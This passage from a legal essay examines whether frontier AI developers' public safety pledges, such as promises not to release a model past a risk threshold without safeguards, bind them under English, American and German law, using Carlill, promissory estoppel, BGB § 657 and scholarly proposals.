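# Can a public AI safety pledge bind its maker without acceptance? Unilateral promises in European civil law

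## What would make an AI safety pledge legally binding?

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since September 2023 such companies have published safety frameworks, which explain how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, the research group that introduced the idea, lists twelve of these frameworks. Sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to write one, and four more joined later. Most of these commitments remain voluntary, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report*, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of them into law.

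The promises in these documents mostly take an if-then form: if tests show that a model can do some dangerous thing, the developer will take a stated measure. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that this form appeals because people who disagree about how near the danger is can still agree on the measure. All twelve developers in METR's December 2025 survey promise safeguards on the models they deploy, and eleven promise to protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. Nine state when or how often they will test. Some promise to publish information. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, has chapters on risk reports, their publication and their review by outsiders. The most far-reaching promises concern halting. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for stopping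 a release, and eight contain conditions for stopping development. After that survey, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. All twelve developers also say they will update their frameworks over time.

A safety pledge is a single promise about future conduct that a developer makes in a safety framework or another public statement. An invented example, the sample pledge, represents many real ones: "We will not release a model that crosses threshold T until safeguards S are in place." The developer puts this sentence on its website, addresses it to nobody in particular and charges nobody for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similar promise from Amazon: "we will not deploy the model until we have implemented appropriate safeguards."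 If the developer then releases a model beyond T without S, whether anyone can take it to court for breaking its word depends on some old distinctions in contract law.

### Promises, contracts and creditors

In private law, an obligation is a bond between particular people. Zimmermann notes in *The Law of Obligations* that the word's root, "lig-", has to do with binding. If Anna lends Ben her bicycle until Friday, Ben has an obligation to bring it back. Ben is the debtor and Anna is the creditor, the civil law term for anyone who has the right to demand performance, whether or not money is owed. If Ben announces at dinner that he will stop smoking, he also makes a promise, and his friends may think less of him if he breaks it, but none of them has a legal right to demand that he keep it.

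People who want to create an obligation usually make a contract, which needs an offer and an acceptance. If Anna offers Ben her bicycle for £100 and he accepts, he can demand the bicycle and she can demand the money. A unilateral promise binds its maker without anyone accepting it. If Anna's announcement "I will give Ben my bicycle on Friday" were such a promise, Ben could demand the bicycle on Friday without having answered her.

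Despite the similar name, a unilateral promise is different from a unilateral contract, a common-law device in which performing a requested act counts as accepting an offer. If Anna posts a notice offering £50 to whoever finds her cat, and Ben finds it, lawyers treat the finding as acceptance. Anna and Ben have therefore formally made an agreement, although they never discussed it.

"Common law" here means the legal systems of England, Ireland, the United States and most other countries that took their law from England, where judges developed contract law case by case. Civil-law systems, such as those of France and Germany, are based on codes whose drafters drew heavily on Roman law. Both kinds of system normally require agreement for a promise to be binding. Common law also requires consideration, which is what the other side gives or promises in exchange. Ungerer (2023) cites the House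 of Lords' definition of consideration as the price of the promise, which can be an act, a forbearance or a promise in return. Consideration can be worth almost nothing, and English judges have accepted chocolate bar wrappers. It can be left out only if the promisor uses a deed, a formal document that makes even a gratuitous promise enforceable. Anna is therefore bound by her promise to sell the bicycle for a pound but not by her promise to give it away.

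Continental judges do not enforce every sincere promise. Ungerer argues that German courts draw nearly the same line as English ones. They do not require consideration, but they refuse to enforce a promise of a gift unless a notary has recorded it or the promisor has already carried it out. In a 2009 case, the sponsor of a German wrestling team had promised the coach 5,000 euros if the team won the national championship, which it did. The German Federal Court of Justice held that this was not a gift, even though the coach's efforts alone could not secure the title. On Ungerer's reading, an English court could have reached the same result by treating the extra training as consideration. A claimant with only a bare promise therefore starts from a weak position in both common-law and civil-law systems, but several civil-law systems also recognise a few kinds of promise that bind without acceptance.

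### How agreement displaced the promise

European civil law recognizes few binding unilateral promises because jurists argued for several centuries about whether a promise can bind by itself, and those who said no mostly won. *Promise, Unilateral*, an entry in Max-EuP 2012, the online version of the Max Planck encyclopedia of European private law, traces the argument back to Rome. In the early Roman contract, the *stipulatio*, the creditor asked whether the debtor promised to do something, and the debtor promised. Because the creditor had asked for the promise, it was already accepted when the debtor made it. An informal promise that nobody had asked for created no obligation.

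Roman law had one marginal exception, the *pollicitatio*. This was a promise to a city to do something for the public benefit, and it bound the promisor even though nobody had accepted it. The jurist Ulpian described it as the promise of the offeror alone, unlike a pact, which is an agreement between two people. Of all the old categories, it looks most like a safety pledge, which a company also makes to a community at large for its benefit. But the Roman promisor had a definite creditor, the city, while the sample pledge names none.

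In the sixteenth century several Spanish theologians and jurists, including Covarruvias, Soto and Molina, held that a promise alone binds its maker. They reasoned from the virtue of fidelity and regarded breach of promise as a sin. Leonardus Lessius disagreed, arguing that a promisor consents to be bound only if the other person accepts. Zimmermann's *Understanding the law in a historical and comparative perspective* describes how Hugo Grotius took up this view in his treatise on war and peace, and how it then passed through Pufendorf and Pothier into French and English law.

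Grotius distinguished two effects of a promise. A promise commits the person who makes it, but it gives someone else a right only if the promisor transfers that right, much as one hands over a thing, and the recipient accepts it. A company can therefore be sincere about its safety pledge, and even have a moral duty to keep it, without anyone outside the company having a right to its performance.

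By the nineteenth century the promise had almost disappeared from the theory of obligations. For Friedrich Carl von Savigny, an obligation arose from the union of two wills, and promises were only a means to that union. The drafters of the Bavarian code of 1756 and the Prussian code of 1794 had already written that a unilateral promise creates no obligation. In 1873, however, Heinrich Siegel argued that the promise was an independent source of obligations, and Franz Philipp von Kübel, who prepared the law of obligations for the German Civil Code (BGB), at first drafted it that way. He abandoned the idea after discussions in the drafting commission but kept a few exceptions, including the promise of a reward, now § 657 BGB. Scots law and some of the Scandinavian systems never gave up the binding promise.

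English law also came to require acceptance, but it kept an older requirement of consideration. Its older forms of action were based on the promise. An informal promise needed consideration to be binding, while a promise under seal, the ancestor of the modern deed, did not. Nineteenth-century treatise writers then added offer and acceptance, which they took from the continental authors English lawyers read widely at the time. Since then, an English claimant who relies on a public promise has had to show both acceptance and consideration.

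### Mrs Carlill and the smoke ball

*Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* shows how a claimant can manage this. The Court of Appeal decided the case in December 1892, though it is usually cited by the date of its law report, 1893. In November 1891 the company had advertised its smoke ball, a device for inhaling carbolic acid through the nose, in the *Pall Mall Gazette*. According to SuperLawGH's *Case Brief*, the company promised £100 to anyone who caught influenza, a cold or any disease caused by taking cold after using the ball three times daily for two weeks, following the printed directions. It added that it had deposited £1,000 with the Alliance Bank in Regent Street, "shewing our sincerity in the matter".

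Louisa Carlill saw the advertisement, bought a ball at a chemist's and used it three times a day from 20 November. Hodder Education Magazines' *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Co (1893)* recounts that she kept this up for about two months and then caught influenza. The company refused to pay. Because she had bought the ball from the chemist, she had no contract of sale with the company and could rely only on the advertisement. Mr Justice Hawkins found for her in July 1892, and the company appealed.

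In Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Co, the company's lawyers argued, among other defences, that its advertisement was a mere puff, or sales talk that nobody takes as a promise. Lord Justice Lindley replied that the company had mentioned its £1,000 bank deposit to persuade readers that it meant what it said. Lord Justice Bowen added that people who make extravagant promises probably do so because it pays them, and that the extravagance is no reason to release them from those promises.

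The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company argued that its promise was too vague because it set no time limit and could be read as protecting a user from influenza for life. The judges disagreed about how long the protection lasted. Lindley preferred a reasonable time after use, which a court could determine by asking a chemist what was in the ball and a physician how long the effect should last. Bowen thought the protection lasted while the buyer went on using the ball. Mrs Carlill fell ill while still using it, so she won on either reading and the court saw no need to choose.

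In Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Co, the company argued that nobody can contract with the whole world. Bowen replied that the company had made an offer to all the world, but a contract only with those who performed the condition on the faith of the advertisement. The company also objected that Mrs Carlill had never told it she accepted. Bowen answered that notice of acceptance is for the benefit of the person making the offer, who can choose to do without it. He gave the example of a man who advertises a reward for his lost dog and does not expect the police to write to him before they start looking. Bowen limited the underlying rule, that two minds must come together, to English law, adding, "I say nothing about the laws of other countries."

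The last defence, lack of consideration, is the one that matters most for safety pledges. The company argued that using the ball and catching influenza were only conditions of payment, and that it had never asked anyone to do anything. Bowen found that the offer itself contained a request to use the ball. Mrs Carlill took on the inconvenience of sniffing carbolic acid three times a day for a fortnight at that request, which was enough to count as consideration. The judges also found a benefit to the company, since people who trust smoke balls enough to use them help to sell more. Lindley added that a company unwary enough to expose itself to many lawsuits must bear the consequences. The court dismissed the appeal.

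The *Solicitors Journal* predicted at once that *Carbolic Smoke Ball* would be the leading authority on contracts by advertisement, and the case history kept by ICLR, the law-report publisher, shows the Court of Appeal still applying it in 2016. Comparative lawyers have been more critical. The entry in Max-EuP 2012 describes the unilateral contract as an invention that forces a one-sided act into a two-sided concept. On its account, Mrs Carlill and the company had never communicated, so it is a fiction to say that their wills concurred. The criticism seems right as history. It also matters in practice, because a claimant who has to rely on contract must find something that can pass for an acceptance.

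### The sample pledge under the same test

A developer would have some trouble passing off the sample pledge as sales talk. Unlike "Safety is at the heart of everything we do", the pledge "We will not release a model that crosses threshold T until safeguards S are in place" describes definite future conduct with a definite trigger. But the developer has supplied nothing like the £1,000 deposit that Lindley and Bowen both relied on in *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball*. A court reading the pledge as an ordinary member of the public would might well ask what in it points to legal liability rather than good intentions.

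Vagueness need not make a pledge unenforceable either. If T is a score on a named test and S is a list of measures, the pledge is much more exact than the advertisement was. If S is only "appropriate safeguards", a court would have to ask experts, as Lindley proposed. They would probably find it harder to agree than his chemist and physician, since Bengio and colleagues report that the frameworks' effectiveness is uncertain and that no standardised external audits exist. Still, judges regularly decide whether precautions were adequate.

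It also does not matter that the developer addressed the whole world. The difficulty is that the pledge does not request anything in return. The smoke ball advertisement specified both an act (using the ball) and an event (catching influenza). Without the act, the company would have been promising a gift of £100 to anyone who caught influenza, and no English court would enforce that promise without a deed. The sample pledge likewise contains only an event, a model crossing T in the developer's own laboratory. It gives readers nothing to do that could count as acceptance or consideration.

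A claimant could argue that the pledge implicitly asks people to subscribe to the developer's models in return for a promise not to release a dangerous one. Bowen did find an implied request in the advertisement, and the reasoning about benefit carries over quite well, because a developer presumably publishes its safety framework in part to win customers' confidence. But Bowen thought that the advertisement pointed its readers directly to the use of the smoke ball. In the sample pledge, the developer describes how it will run its own business, and the protection covers subscribers and non-subscribers alike. A subscriber who pays twenty dollars a month has given something of value, but in exchange for access to a chatbot.

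American law has the same requirement. H2O's *Grounds for Enforcing Promises*, part of an open-access casebook, includes authority for the rule that giving up any legal right "at the request of another party" is sufficient consideration. The rule does not cover a person who gives up a right unasked.

Bowen described the smoke ball advertisement as an offer to become liable to anyone who performs the condition before the company retracts it. Even if a court found an offer in the sample pledge, the developer could therefore withdraw it for everyone who had not yet acted. Developers do withdraw such promises. In its first framework, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the substantially different version that replaced the earlier ones in February 2026.

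### Reliance in place of a bargain

Courts in England and the United States have long recognised that requiring a bargain can be harsh on people who relied on a promise and suffered for it. Both countries offer a remedy called promissory estoppel, but it gives English claimants much less than American ones.

In England the modern doctrine comes from the *High Trees* case of 1947, in which a landlord had agreed to take a lower rent during the war. Mr Justice Denning said that the landlord could not go back on its word for that period, even though the tenant had given nothing in return. Alexi's *The High Trees Principle* quotes his later restatement of the principle. Under it, if one party makes the other a promise that is intended to affect their legal relations and to be acted on, and the other takes him at his word and acts on it, the promisor must accept those relations as the promise has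 modified them.

That restatement comes from *Combe v Combe* (1951). A husband had promised his wife £100 a year free of tax and did not pay. She had given no consideration, so she relied on *High Trees* to sue him. The Court of Appeal rejected her claim because promissory estoppel prevents a person from insisting on strict legal rights where that would be unjust, but does not create a new right to sue. Lord Justice Birkett adopted the phrase still used for this limit, "a shield and not a sword". The wife had refrained from claiming maintenance, but LawTeacher's *Combe v Combe* explains that this was not consideration because her husband had not requested it. The page, updated in March 2026, confirms that the case is still good law.

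This leaves the sample pledge with very little legal effect. A member of the public has no legal relations with the developer for the pledge to modify. A business customer does. If the developer released a model in breach of the pledge, the customer walked away from a long contract, and the developer sued for the remaining fees, the customer could raise the pledge as a defence. But the customer would have to show that the developer meant the pledge to change the terms between them, and a successful defence would only save the customer some money, without stopping the release.

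American courts went further, enforcing certain promises within families and to charities without any bargain, and nobody thought the results wrong. H2O's *Promissory estoppel* explains that the drafters of the first Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of American case law, wrote § 90 to cover these decisions separately, so that they would stop confusing the law of consideration. Samuel Williston had coined the term "promissory estoppel" for them in his 1920 treatise. Section 90 later reached beyond family and charity cases, although some people had expected it to stay within them. In Chicago-Kent's *Drennan v. Star Paving Co*, a Californian case, a contractor had used a paving company's bid to calculate its own price for a project, and the paving company then refused to do the work for the amount it had bid. The court found no option supported by consideration and no contract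 binding both sides, but it held the company to its bid because the contractor had relied on it.

Under the current text, H2O's *Restatement (2d) 90 Promise Reasonably Inducing Action or Forbearance*, a claimant has to show

- a promise,
- which the promisor should reasonably have expected to induce action or forbearance by the promisee or a third person,
- which did induce it, and
- which the court must enforce because injustice is otherwise unavoidable.

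The court may limit the remedy as justice requires. The first Restatement, which the court applied in *Drennan*, required action "of a definite and substantial character". The second Restatement removed those words and added a rule that a charitable subscription binds without proof of reliance. That rule does not apply here, since the developer has not promised a donation.

This list does not include a request, so § 90 removes the obstacle that defeats the sample pledge under *Carlill*. The remaining questions are factual, such as whether someone acted because of the pledge and can prove it. A hospital group might have chosen one developer over a cheaper rival because of the pledge, then spent a year building its systems around that developer's models. An engineer might have turned down another job for the same reason. Both have acted on the pledge and might be able to prove it. An ordinary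 citizen who fears a dangerous model, or has been harmed by one, has usually not acted on the pledge and may never have read it.

The developer's best reply is that it could not reasonably have expected anyone sensible to rearrange their affairs around a policy it openly planned to revise. Anthropic (2026) called its policy a "voluntary framework" when announcing version 3.0. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, as quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*, the companies undertook not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, but also warned that their approaches "may evolve in the future". This reply is strong against a complaint that the developer changed the pledge, but much weaker against a complaint that the developer broke it while it was still on the website.

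The requirement of injustice is a further obstacle for anyone who wants to stop a release. The hospital group's loss is the cost of moving to another supplier, which money can repair. A judge with discretion to limit the remedy would probably award compensation and allow the release.

### How a common-law claim might still succeed

A safety pledge can still be made enforceable at common law, most simply by putting it into an ordinary contract. A bank that buys access to a model can insist on a clause requiring the developer to follow its safety framework. The bank's fee is then consideration for that promise as well as the developer's others, which removes the doctrinal problems. A developer that wanted to bind itself without payment could execute a deed in favour of a named body, such as a charity or a university. Both routes require the developer to cooperate, and a published pledge does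 not show that it is willing to do so.

Without that cooperation, a claimant would want a pledge that looks more like the smoke ball advertisement. If a developer wrote "sign up by March, and we promise that no model will go out without safeguards S", a court could treat signing up as the requested act, however little effort it took. Such wording is more likely to appear in marketing emails, sales presentations and recruitment letters than in the safety framework itself. Promises in those materials would also help an American claimant under § 90, because a developer should expect a customer or job candidate to act on a promise it makes directly to them.

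Claimants and regulators in the United States can also rely on law other than the law of promises. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so the duty comes from the statute. The Federal Trade Commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and a law firm's note, *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren’t just voluntary*, argues that it could enforce the voluntary commitments AI companies gave the White House in 2023 even without a contract.

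On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco to halt further development, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies, as its title indicates, on a Californian statute about business practices, not on breach of contract. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI came closer to a claim about a founding promise. He accused OpenAI's leaders of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning its original mission, and asked for $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and for an end to the for-profit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). In May an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed. The jury therefore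 did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, as Michigan Public (2026) reported.

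## Does the German promise of reward reach a safety pledge?

In Germany, Mrs Carlill could probably have won without showing that she had accepted anything. Under the German Civil Code (BGB) rules on the promise of reward, or *Auslobung*, a public promise to pay for a stated act binds its maker even if nobody accepts it. No other rule in the code comes as close to covering a promise made to everybody, so this is the natural place to look for a German basis for enforcing a safety pledge.

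### What the code requires

Suppose Anna, now living in Munich, puts up a notice offering €50 to whoever finds her cat. In the translation on LawEuro's *Title 11. Promise of a reward* (2021), § 657 requires anyone who publicly announces a reward for an act to pay it to whoever does the act. Producing a result, such as the return of a cat, counts as an act.

The announcement must go to people whom Anna cannot identify in advance. According to *Comparative View of Public Promise of Reward* (Džipković, 2024), this matters more than how many people read it. Anna could address only vets or only the members of a club. A post on a public social media profile would also qualify. She must also intend to create a legal relationship, and German law judges that intent by an objective standard, not by her private thoughts.

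The notice has to describe an act that is clear, possible and lawful, and a reward that is definite enough to claim, so an offer of "a valuable reward" is not binding. The reward must also leave the finder better off. Bromme (2024), in *Preisausschreiben*, a Munich dissertation on prize competitions, gives the example of a thing that costs far more to store than it is worth. If the finder has to take it at once, Anna has not promised a reward. A riding horse does count, although horses are expensive to keep, because the winner need not claim it.

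The clearest practical sign that § 657 requires no agreement is that Ben can claim the €50 even if he never saw the notice. An English court would reject his claim if he had never heard of the reward, because nobody can accept an offer they don't know about. On Džipković's account, Ben can claim under § 657 even if he found the cat before Anna put the notice up, and even if he is a child who could not make a contract, because finding a cat is a physical act and not a legal declaration.

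If several people do the act, the first one takes the reward. People who do it at the same moment share it equally, or draw lots if it cannot be divided. If several people contributed to a single result, the person who promised the reward divides it among them using reasonable discretion.

Until someone has done the act, Anna can revoke her promise under § 658, either in the way she announced it or by a special announcement. She can waive this right, and a deadline in the notice is presumed to be a waiver. Without a waiver, a neighbour who has searched for a week when Anna revokes gets no reward. Džipković notes that German law does not reimburse his expenses either, on the view that he had only an expectation of a right and that a duty to compensate him would restrict Anna's freedom to revoke.

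A prize competition, a special case covered by § 661, is valid only if the announcement sets a deadline for entries. A judge named in the announcement decides who has won, or the organiser does if no judge is named, and the participants must accept the decision. Bromme counts hackathons among the newer forms of such competitions. An AI developer that gave outsiders two weeks to break a model's safeguards, with a jury to pick the best attack, would probably be running one.

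The other provision, § 661a, deals with businesses that send consumers letters of the "you have won a car" kind. If the design of the letter creates the impression that the consumer has won a prize, the business must hand the prize over. The consumer need not do anything to earn it, and the small print in which the sender denies having promised anything does not help if the overall impression is otherwise. (A consumer whose letter came from abroad must also find a court with jurisdiction.)

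### Why the code has so few binding promises

These rules are exceptions to the general rule in § 311(1) BGB that creating an obligation by legal transaction requires a contract between the parties, unless a statute provides otherwise.

The code would enforce more promises if von Kübel's original proposal had survived. Bromme reports that von Kübel wanted promises to bind without acceptance because of the needs of commerce and the freedom of the promisor's will. Von Kübel saw no reason why the force of one person's promise should depend on another person's will. His model would have covered rewards, bearer bonds (papers that promise payment to whoever holds them) and contracts for the benefit of third parties.

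After von Kübel gave up the idea, the first draft of the code adopted the opposite rule. Under § 342, a unilateral promise that nobody had accepted was not binding unless statute provided otherwise. According to Bromme, the drafters explained that they had allowed promises of reward, foundations and bearer bonds to bind without acceptance, and did not want anyone to build a general principle out of these three.

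The final code left out § 342, which had declared the unilateral promise void, and instead required a contract, in the sentence that is now § 311(1). Bromme does not think the new wording leaves room for other unilateral promises. In his view the code contains a closed list of permitted unilateral transactions, and only two of them, the promise of reward and the prize competition, let a person take on a debt in the law of obligations. Džipković also describes a closed list, but hers includes foundations and bonds.

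The rule applies even where a contract serves little purpose. If Anna wants to bind herself to give Ben her bicycle, she needs Ben's agreement as well as a notary, even though he is unlikely to object. Bromme observes that the German constitution does not require this rule. The legislature could let donors bind themselves by a declaration alone, but has not done so.

### A bug bounty for an AI model

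AI developers do make some public promises that resemble Anna's notice. In a bug bounty programme, an organisation pays outsiders who find and report security flaws in its systems. The Chamber of Commerce and Industry for Munich and Upper Bavaria runs one under German law, and its terms, in IHK für München und Oberbayern's *Indications of Vulnerabilities*, are a convenient model. It grades each flaw on a standard severity scale from 0.1 to 10 and pays according to the grade:

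| Severity | Score | Reward before tax |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1–3.9 | up to €100 |
| Medium | 4.0–6.9 | €100–500 |
| High | 7.0–8.9 | €500–1,000 |
| Critical | 9.0–10.0 | over €1,000 |

Suppose an AI developer published the same terms for its chatbot, and a researcher reported a flaw that let strangers read other users' conversations. The developer's promise would easily meet most of the requirements of § 657. The developer has announced the programme on its website to people it cannot identify. It has also specified the result it will reward, which is a report of a flaw in a listed system with proof that someone could exploit it. The chamber pays only for the first report of each flaw, as § 659 would provide anyway. It excludes its current and former employees and its suppliers, which is allowed because a promisor may limit who can earn a reward.

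The amount is less certain. The chamber reserves the right to determine the payout, and "up to €100" could in theory mean one euro. But § 657 does not require an exact figure as long as the reward can be determined, and the bands and the severity scale could help a court determine it. German law generally expects a party who may set the size of a payment to set it fairly. A researcher who reports a critical flaw would have a good claim to more than €1,000, while one who reports a trivial flaw might have a claim to very little.

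The rules of conduct raise the question of whether the programme is really a contract. The chamber's participants must not change any data, install hidden access or try to overload its systems, and flaws may become public only after the chamber has repaired them. A promisor can bind itself alone, but it cannot bind anyone else that way. Bromme derives this from the constitutional protection of private autonomy, under which nobody acquires a duty to perform through another person's declaration. The rules therefore work best as part of the description of the act. A researcher who publishes a flaw too early has not done what the notice asked for and loses the reward, but has not broken a promise to keep quiet, having never made one. (Criminal law and the law of torts apply to hackers in any case, as the chamber's page warns.)

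A developer that wants more than this needs a contract. If it makes researchers register, tick a box and promise confidentiality, it has their agreement and can sue them for breach. The reward may then also be due under the contract, and a researcher who never registered might have to rely on § 657, if the terms allow it. The invoice that the chamber requests before paying does not change the analysis, because it concerns how the money is paid out and comes after the researcher has earned it.

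A German court would enforce the developer's promise in both forms. The developer could close the programme at any time, but only by a public announcement, and it would still owe the reward to anyone who had already reported a flaw.

### The sample pledge offers no reward

The sample pledge, not to release a model beyond threshold T without safeguards S, is like the bug bounty only in that both are announced publicly. The maker offers no reward and doesn't ask anyone to do anything.

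Under § 657, the reward goes to the person who has done the act, in return for doing it. German prize competitions sometimes confer only a title or an award, so a claimant might argue that safety itself is the reward, since everyone is better off if dangerous models stay in the laboratory. But the developer's restraint would benefit all of its neighbours equally, including those who had done nothing to earn it.

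The missing act is the more serious defect, because under § 657 the act also identifies the creditor. When Anna puts up her notice, she does not know whom she will owe €50, and she finds out when somebody brings back the cat. The sample pledge describes only the developer's own conduct, so there is no act by which a particular person could become entitled to performance.

A developer could fix both defects by adding a sentence: "We will pay €100,000 to the first person who proves that we released a model beyond T without S." This promise has an act, a reward and a future creditor. German law does not enforce bets, so a court would have to be satisfied that the promise was not one. Džipković mentions the promisor's own economic interest in the result as one way to tell such a promise from a bet, and a developer has an obvious interest in learning about lapses in its own procedures. If the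 developer also promised to keep the offer open until a stated date, it would, in case of doubt, have given up its right to revoke the offer before then. The developer would owe money after a breach, but § 657 would still not give anyone a right to stop the release.

### Could an analogy close the gap?

German judges sometimes apply a statutory rule to a case outside its wording. To do so, they must find that the legislature unintentionally left a gap in the statute and that the case is similar enough to those the rule covers to deserve the same treatment.

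The history of § 311(1) makes an unintended gap very hard to show. The drafters considered whether promises in general should bind without acceptance, decided that they should not, and worried that somebody would later generalise from the reward. Although they had never seen a safety framework, an analogy from § 657 to the sample pledge would be that kind of generalisation. When the legislature later wanted another exception, it enacted one by inserting § 661a.

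A safety pledge also bears only a weak resemblance to a promise of reward. Bromme explains the promise of reward as a substitute for hiring a broker or concluding several contracts for services. The promisor wants a result, does not know who can deliver it, and pays whoever does. It would be unfair to the finder if Anna kept both the cat and the €50, but a person who reads a safety pledge and does nothing has no similar grievance.

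A claimant would do better to start from § 661a. A business that sends out false prize notices gains customers by appearing to make a promise, and the law holds it to that apparent promise. A similar argument could be made about a developer that wins customers with a safety pledge it does not mean to keep. But a prize notice goes to a particular consumer and names a particular prize, so it is clear who may claim and what they may claim. The sample pledge does not say who may claim, so a court would have to invent the answer.

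Bromme also develops a constitutional argument further than most. The German Basic Law protects private autonomy, which he argues includes a freedom to bind oneself by unilateral declaration. The legislature must leave adequate room for that freedom. If a developer wanted to bind itself to the public and the BGB offered no means, one could question whether the legislature had done so. Bromme thinks the promise of reward and the prize competition suffice. The argument protects people who want to bind themselves, so it is ill-suited for use against a developer that denies ever having wanted to.

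### The case against requiring a contract

Current German law therefore gives no basis for treating the sample pledge as a binding unilateral promise. A minority of German scholars has argued for about 150 years that the law is wrong on this point, and some of their arguments are good.

According to Džipković, Siegel answered the objection that a debt needs a creditor by splitting the promise into two duties. The first is not to revoke the promise, and the second is to perform it. A person can owe the first duty to nobody in particular, but the second arises only when there is a definite promisee. Anna is therefore bound from the moment she puts up her notice, but she owes €50 only when Ben appears.

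This fits the bug bounty well but the sample pledge only in part. A developer could owe the world a duty not to go back on its word, but Siegel's second duty needs a definite person, and the pledge never produces one. Even under the theory most favourable to unilateral promises, the developer might be unable to withdraw the pledge while nobody could demand that it comply.

Philipp Heck, writing in the 1920s, attacked the requirement of a contract from the perspective of the person receiving the promise. As Bromme summarises him, he thought the requirement contradicted private autonomy and the protection of reliance. In his view, if Anna wants to give Ben a claim against her or release him from a debt, no opposing interest deserves protection. Heck called the requirement an anachronism from an age when the law confined people to a few fixed forms of transaction.

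Defenders of § 311(1) have replied that nobody should have a claim forced on them. A creditor can suffer small disadvantages, such as having to pay the debtor's extra costs after refusing a delivery. Bromme concedes that this matters little in practice when the reward is money, and another critic, Hans Stoll, denied that the unwanted claim was a serious legal problem at all. It is surely not a serious problem for safety pledges, since it is hard to think of anyone whom a right to safer AI models would burden.

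Their other, stronger reply is that acceptance helps to separate a binding promise from a statement of what somebody plans to do. If Ben says at dinner that he will stop smoking, a court need not inquire into what he meant, because there was no agreement. Without the requirement, judges would have to decide for every public announcement whether its maker had intended a legal obligation. They already do this for rewards, but they would find it hard with a safety framework, which mixes promises, plans and descriptions of present practice. Heck's argument shows that German law could safely enforce more unilateral promises than it does, but it doesn't establish which corporate statements are promises.

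If Ben owes Anna €100 and she tells him to forget about it, § 397 BGB requires his agreement before the debt disappears. According to Bromme, Jens Kleinschmidt has more recently doubted that this requirement of a contract is absolute, and would allow Anna to waive her claim alone. His view could help researchers if an AI developer declared that it would not claim damages from those who had tested its models in good faith. The sample pledge, however, would have to create a debt, and a unilateral waiver is easier to justify because it only takes something away from the person who declares it.

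Johannes Köndgen went further in 1981 with a book whose title translates as *Self-binding without contract*, which Bromme lists among the criticisms of the contract principle. Leyens (2017), in *Self-commitments and the Binding Force of Self-regulation with Respect to Third Parties*, places the book in a line of German work which holds, with qualifications, that privately made rules can have legal effects if they are legitimate. The signs of legitimacy include the consent of those affected, their participation in making the rules, and the rules' usefulness to the group. As Leyens points out, these tests suit a relationship in which one party makes rules for another, such as a bank and its customers. A developer that writes a safety framework makes rules for itself, which nobody doubts it may do. The open question is whether an outsider can hold it to them.

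### Beckers on corporate codes

Anna Beckers makes the most developed argument for enforcing such documents. She writes about corporate codes of conduct, in which multinational companies promise, for example, that their suppliers will not use child labour. These codes closely resemble safety frameworks. In both cases, a company voluntarily writes and publishes a document, addressed to everyone, on matters of public interest that legislation has not fully covered.

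*Taking corporate codes seriously* (Beckers, 2014) explains that if a company writes its code into a contract, or into the standard terms that accompany one, the code binds it like any other term. The question is harder when the code remains a public declaration. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart*, an American case about the retailer's code for its suppliers, the declaration had no contractual effect. Beckers treats this as one possible answer among several and argues for a different one under German and English law.

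She looks at the language of the codes that companies publish, the companies' motives and the expectations that the codes create in society. She concludes that the codes are deliberate promises rather than mere politeness, and that companies want other people to believe them and act accordingly. From this she derives three ways of holding a company to its code, depending on who is complaining.

She would let other actors in the market enforce the code as a unilateral promise if they relied on it, because the company addressed it to them in order to bring about contracts. In Germany, this would mean widening the few narrow categories in which the law already enforces promises to consumers. The rule on prize notices in § 661a is an obvious candidate. The hospital group that relied on a safety pledge would be a suitable claimant, much as it would be under § 90 of the American Restatement.

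Beckers also proposes reading the company's public code into its later contracts. German courts interpret a contract in light of its circumstances, and a customer who buys from a company with a well-known code may reasonably understand the code to be part of the deal. English courts could reach a similar result by implying a term in fact. On this view, the pledge became binding as part of the contract that the hospital group later signed with the developer, so the group need not show that it was binding when published.

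The general public has neither bought anything nor relied on the code in a market. Beckers suggests that people the code was meant to protect could get compensation through a duty of care in tort, which does not require treating the code as an enforceable promise.

She also thinks the most suitable remedy is an order to perform, because a code regulates a matter of public interest and damages for a disappointed customer would not serve its purpose. The customer would enforce the code for the public's benefit. Protected third parties could do so where national law gives them a right, and she wants the law to explore collective actions. Beckers (2016), in *Regulating corporate regulators through contract law*, argues more generally that corporate codes are a genuine form of regulation, so private law has to become more regulatory in dealing with them.

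Much of this applies to frontier developers, who also publish their frameworks deliberately. But a pledge about threshold T and safeguards S may depend on tests that only the developer can run, whereas a rule against child labour in a factory describes conduct that outsiders can recognise. Beckers also presents her proposals as reforms. She does not claim that a German court would now enforce a published code as a freestanding promise, and the closed list behind § 311(1) suggests that it would not. A court could take the route through later contracts much more easily, since it uses ordinary interpretation and leaves § 311(1) unchanged.

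### Leyens on statements that bind until withdrawn

Leyens is more cautious about the same kind of document. He studies companies and professionals that commit themselves to standards outside the law, and asks how this affects people who are not party to any agreement about it. He identifies norm, contract, charter and disclosure as four mechanisms by which such a commitment can bind.

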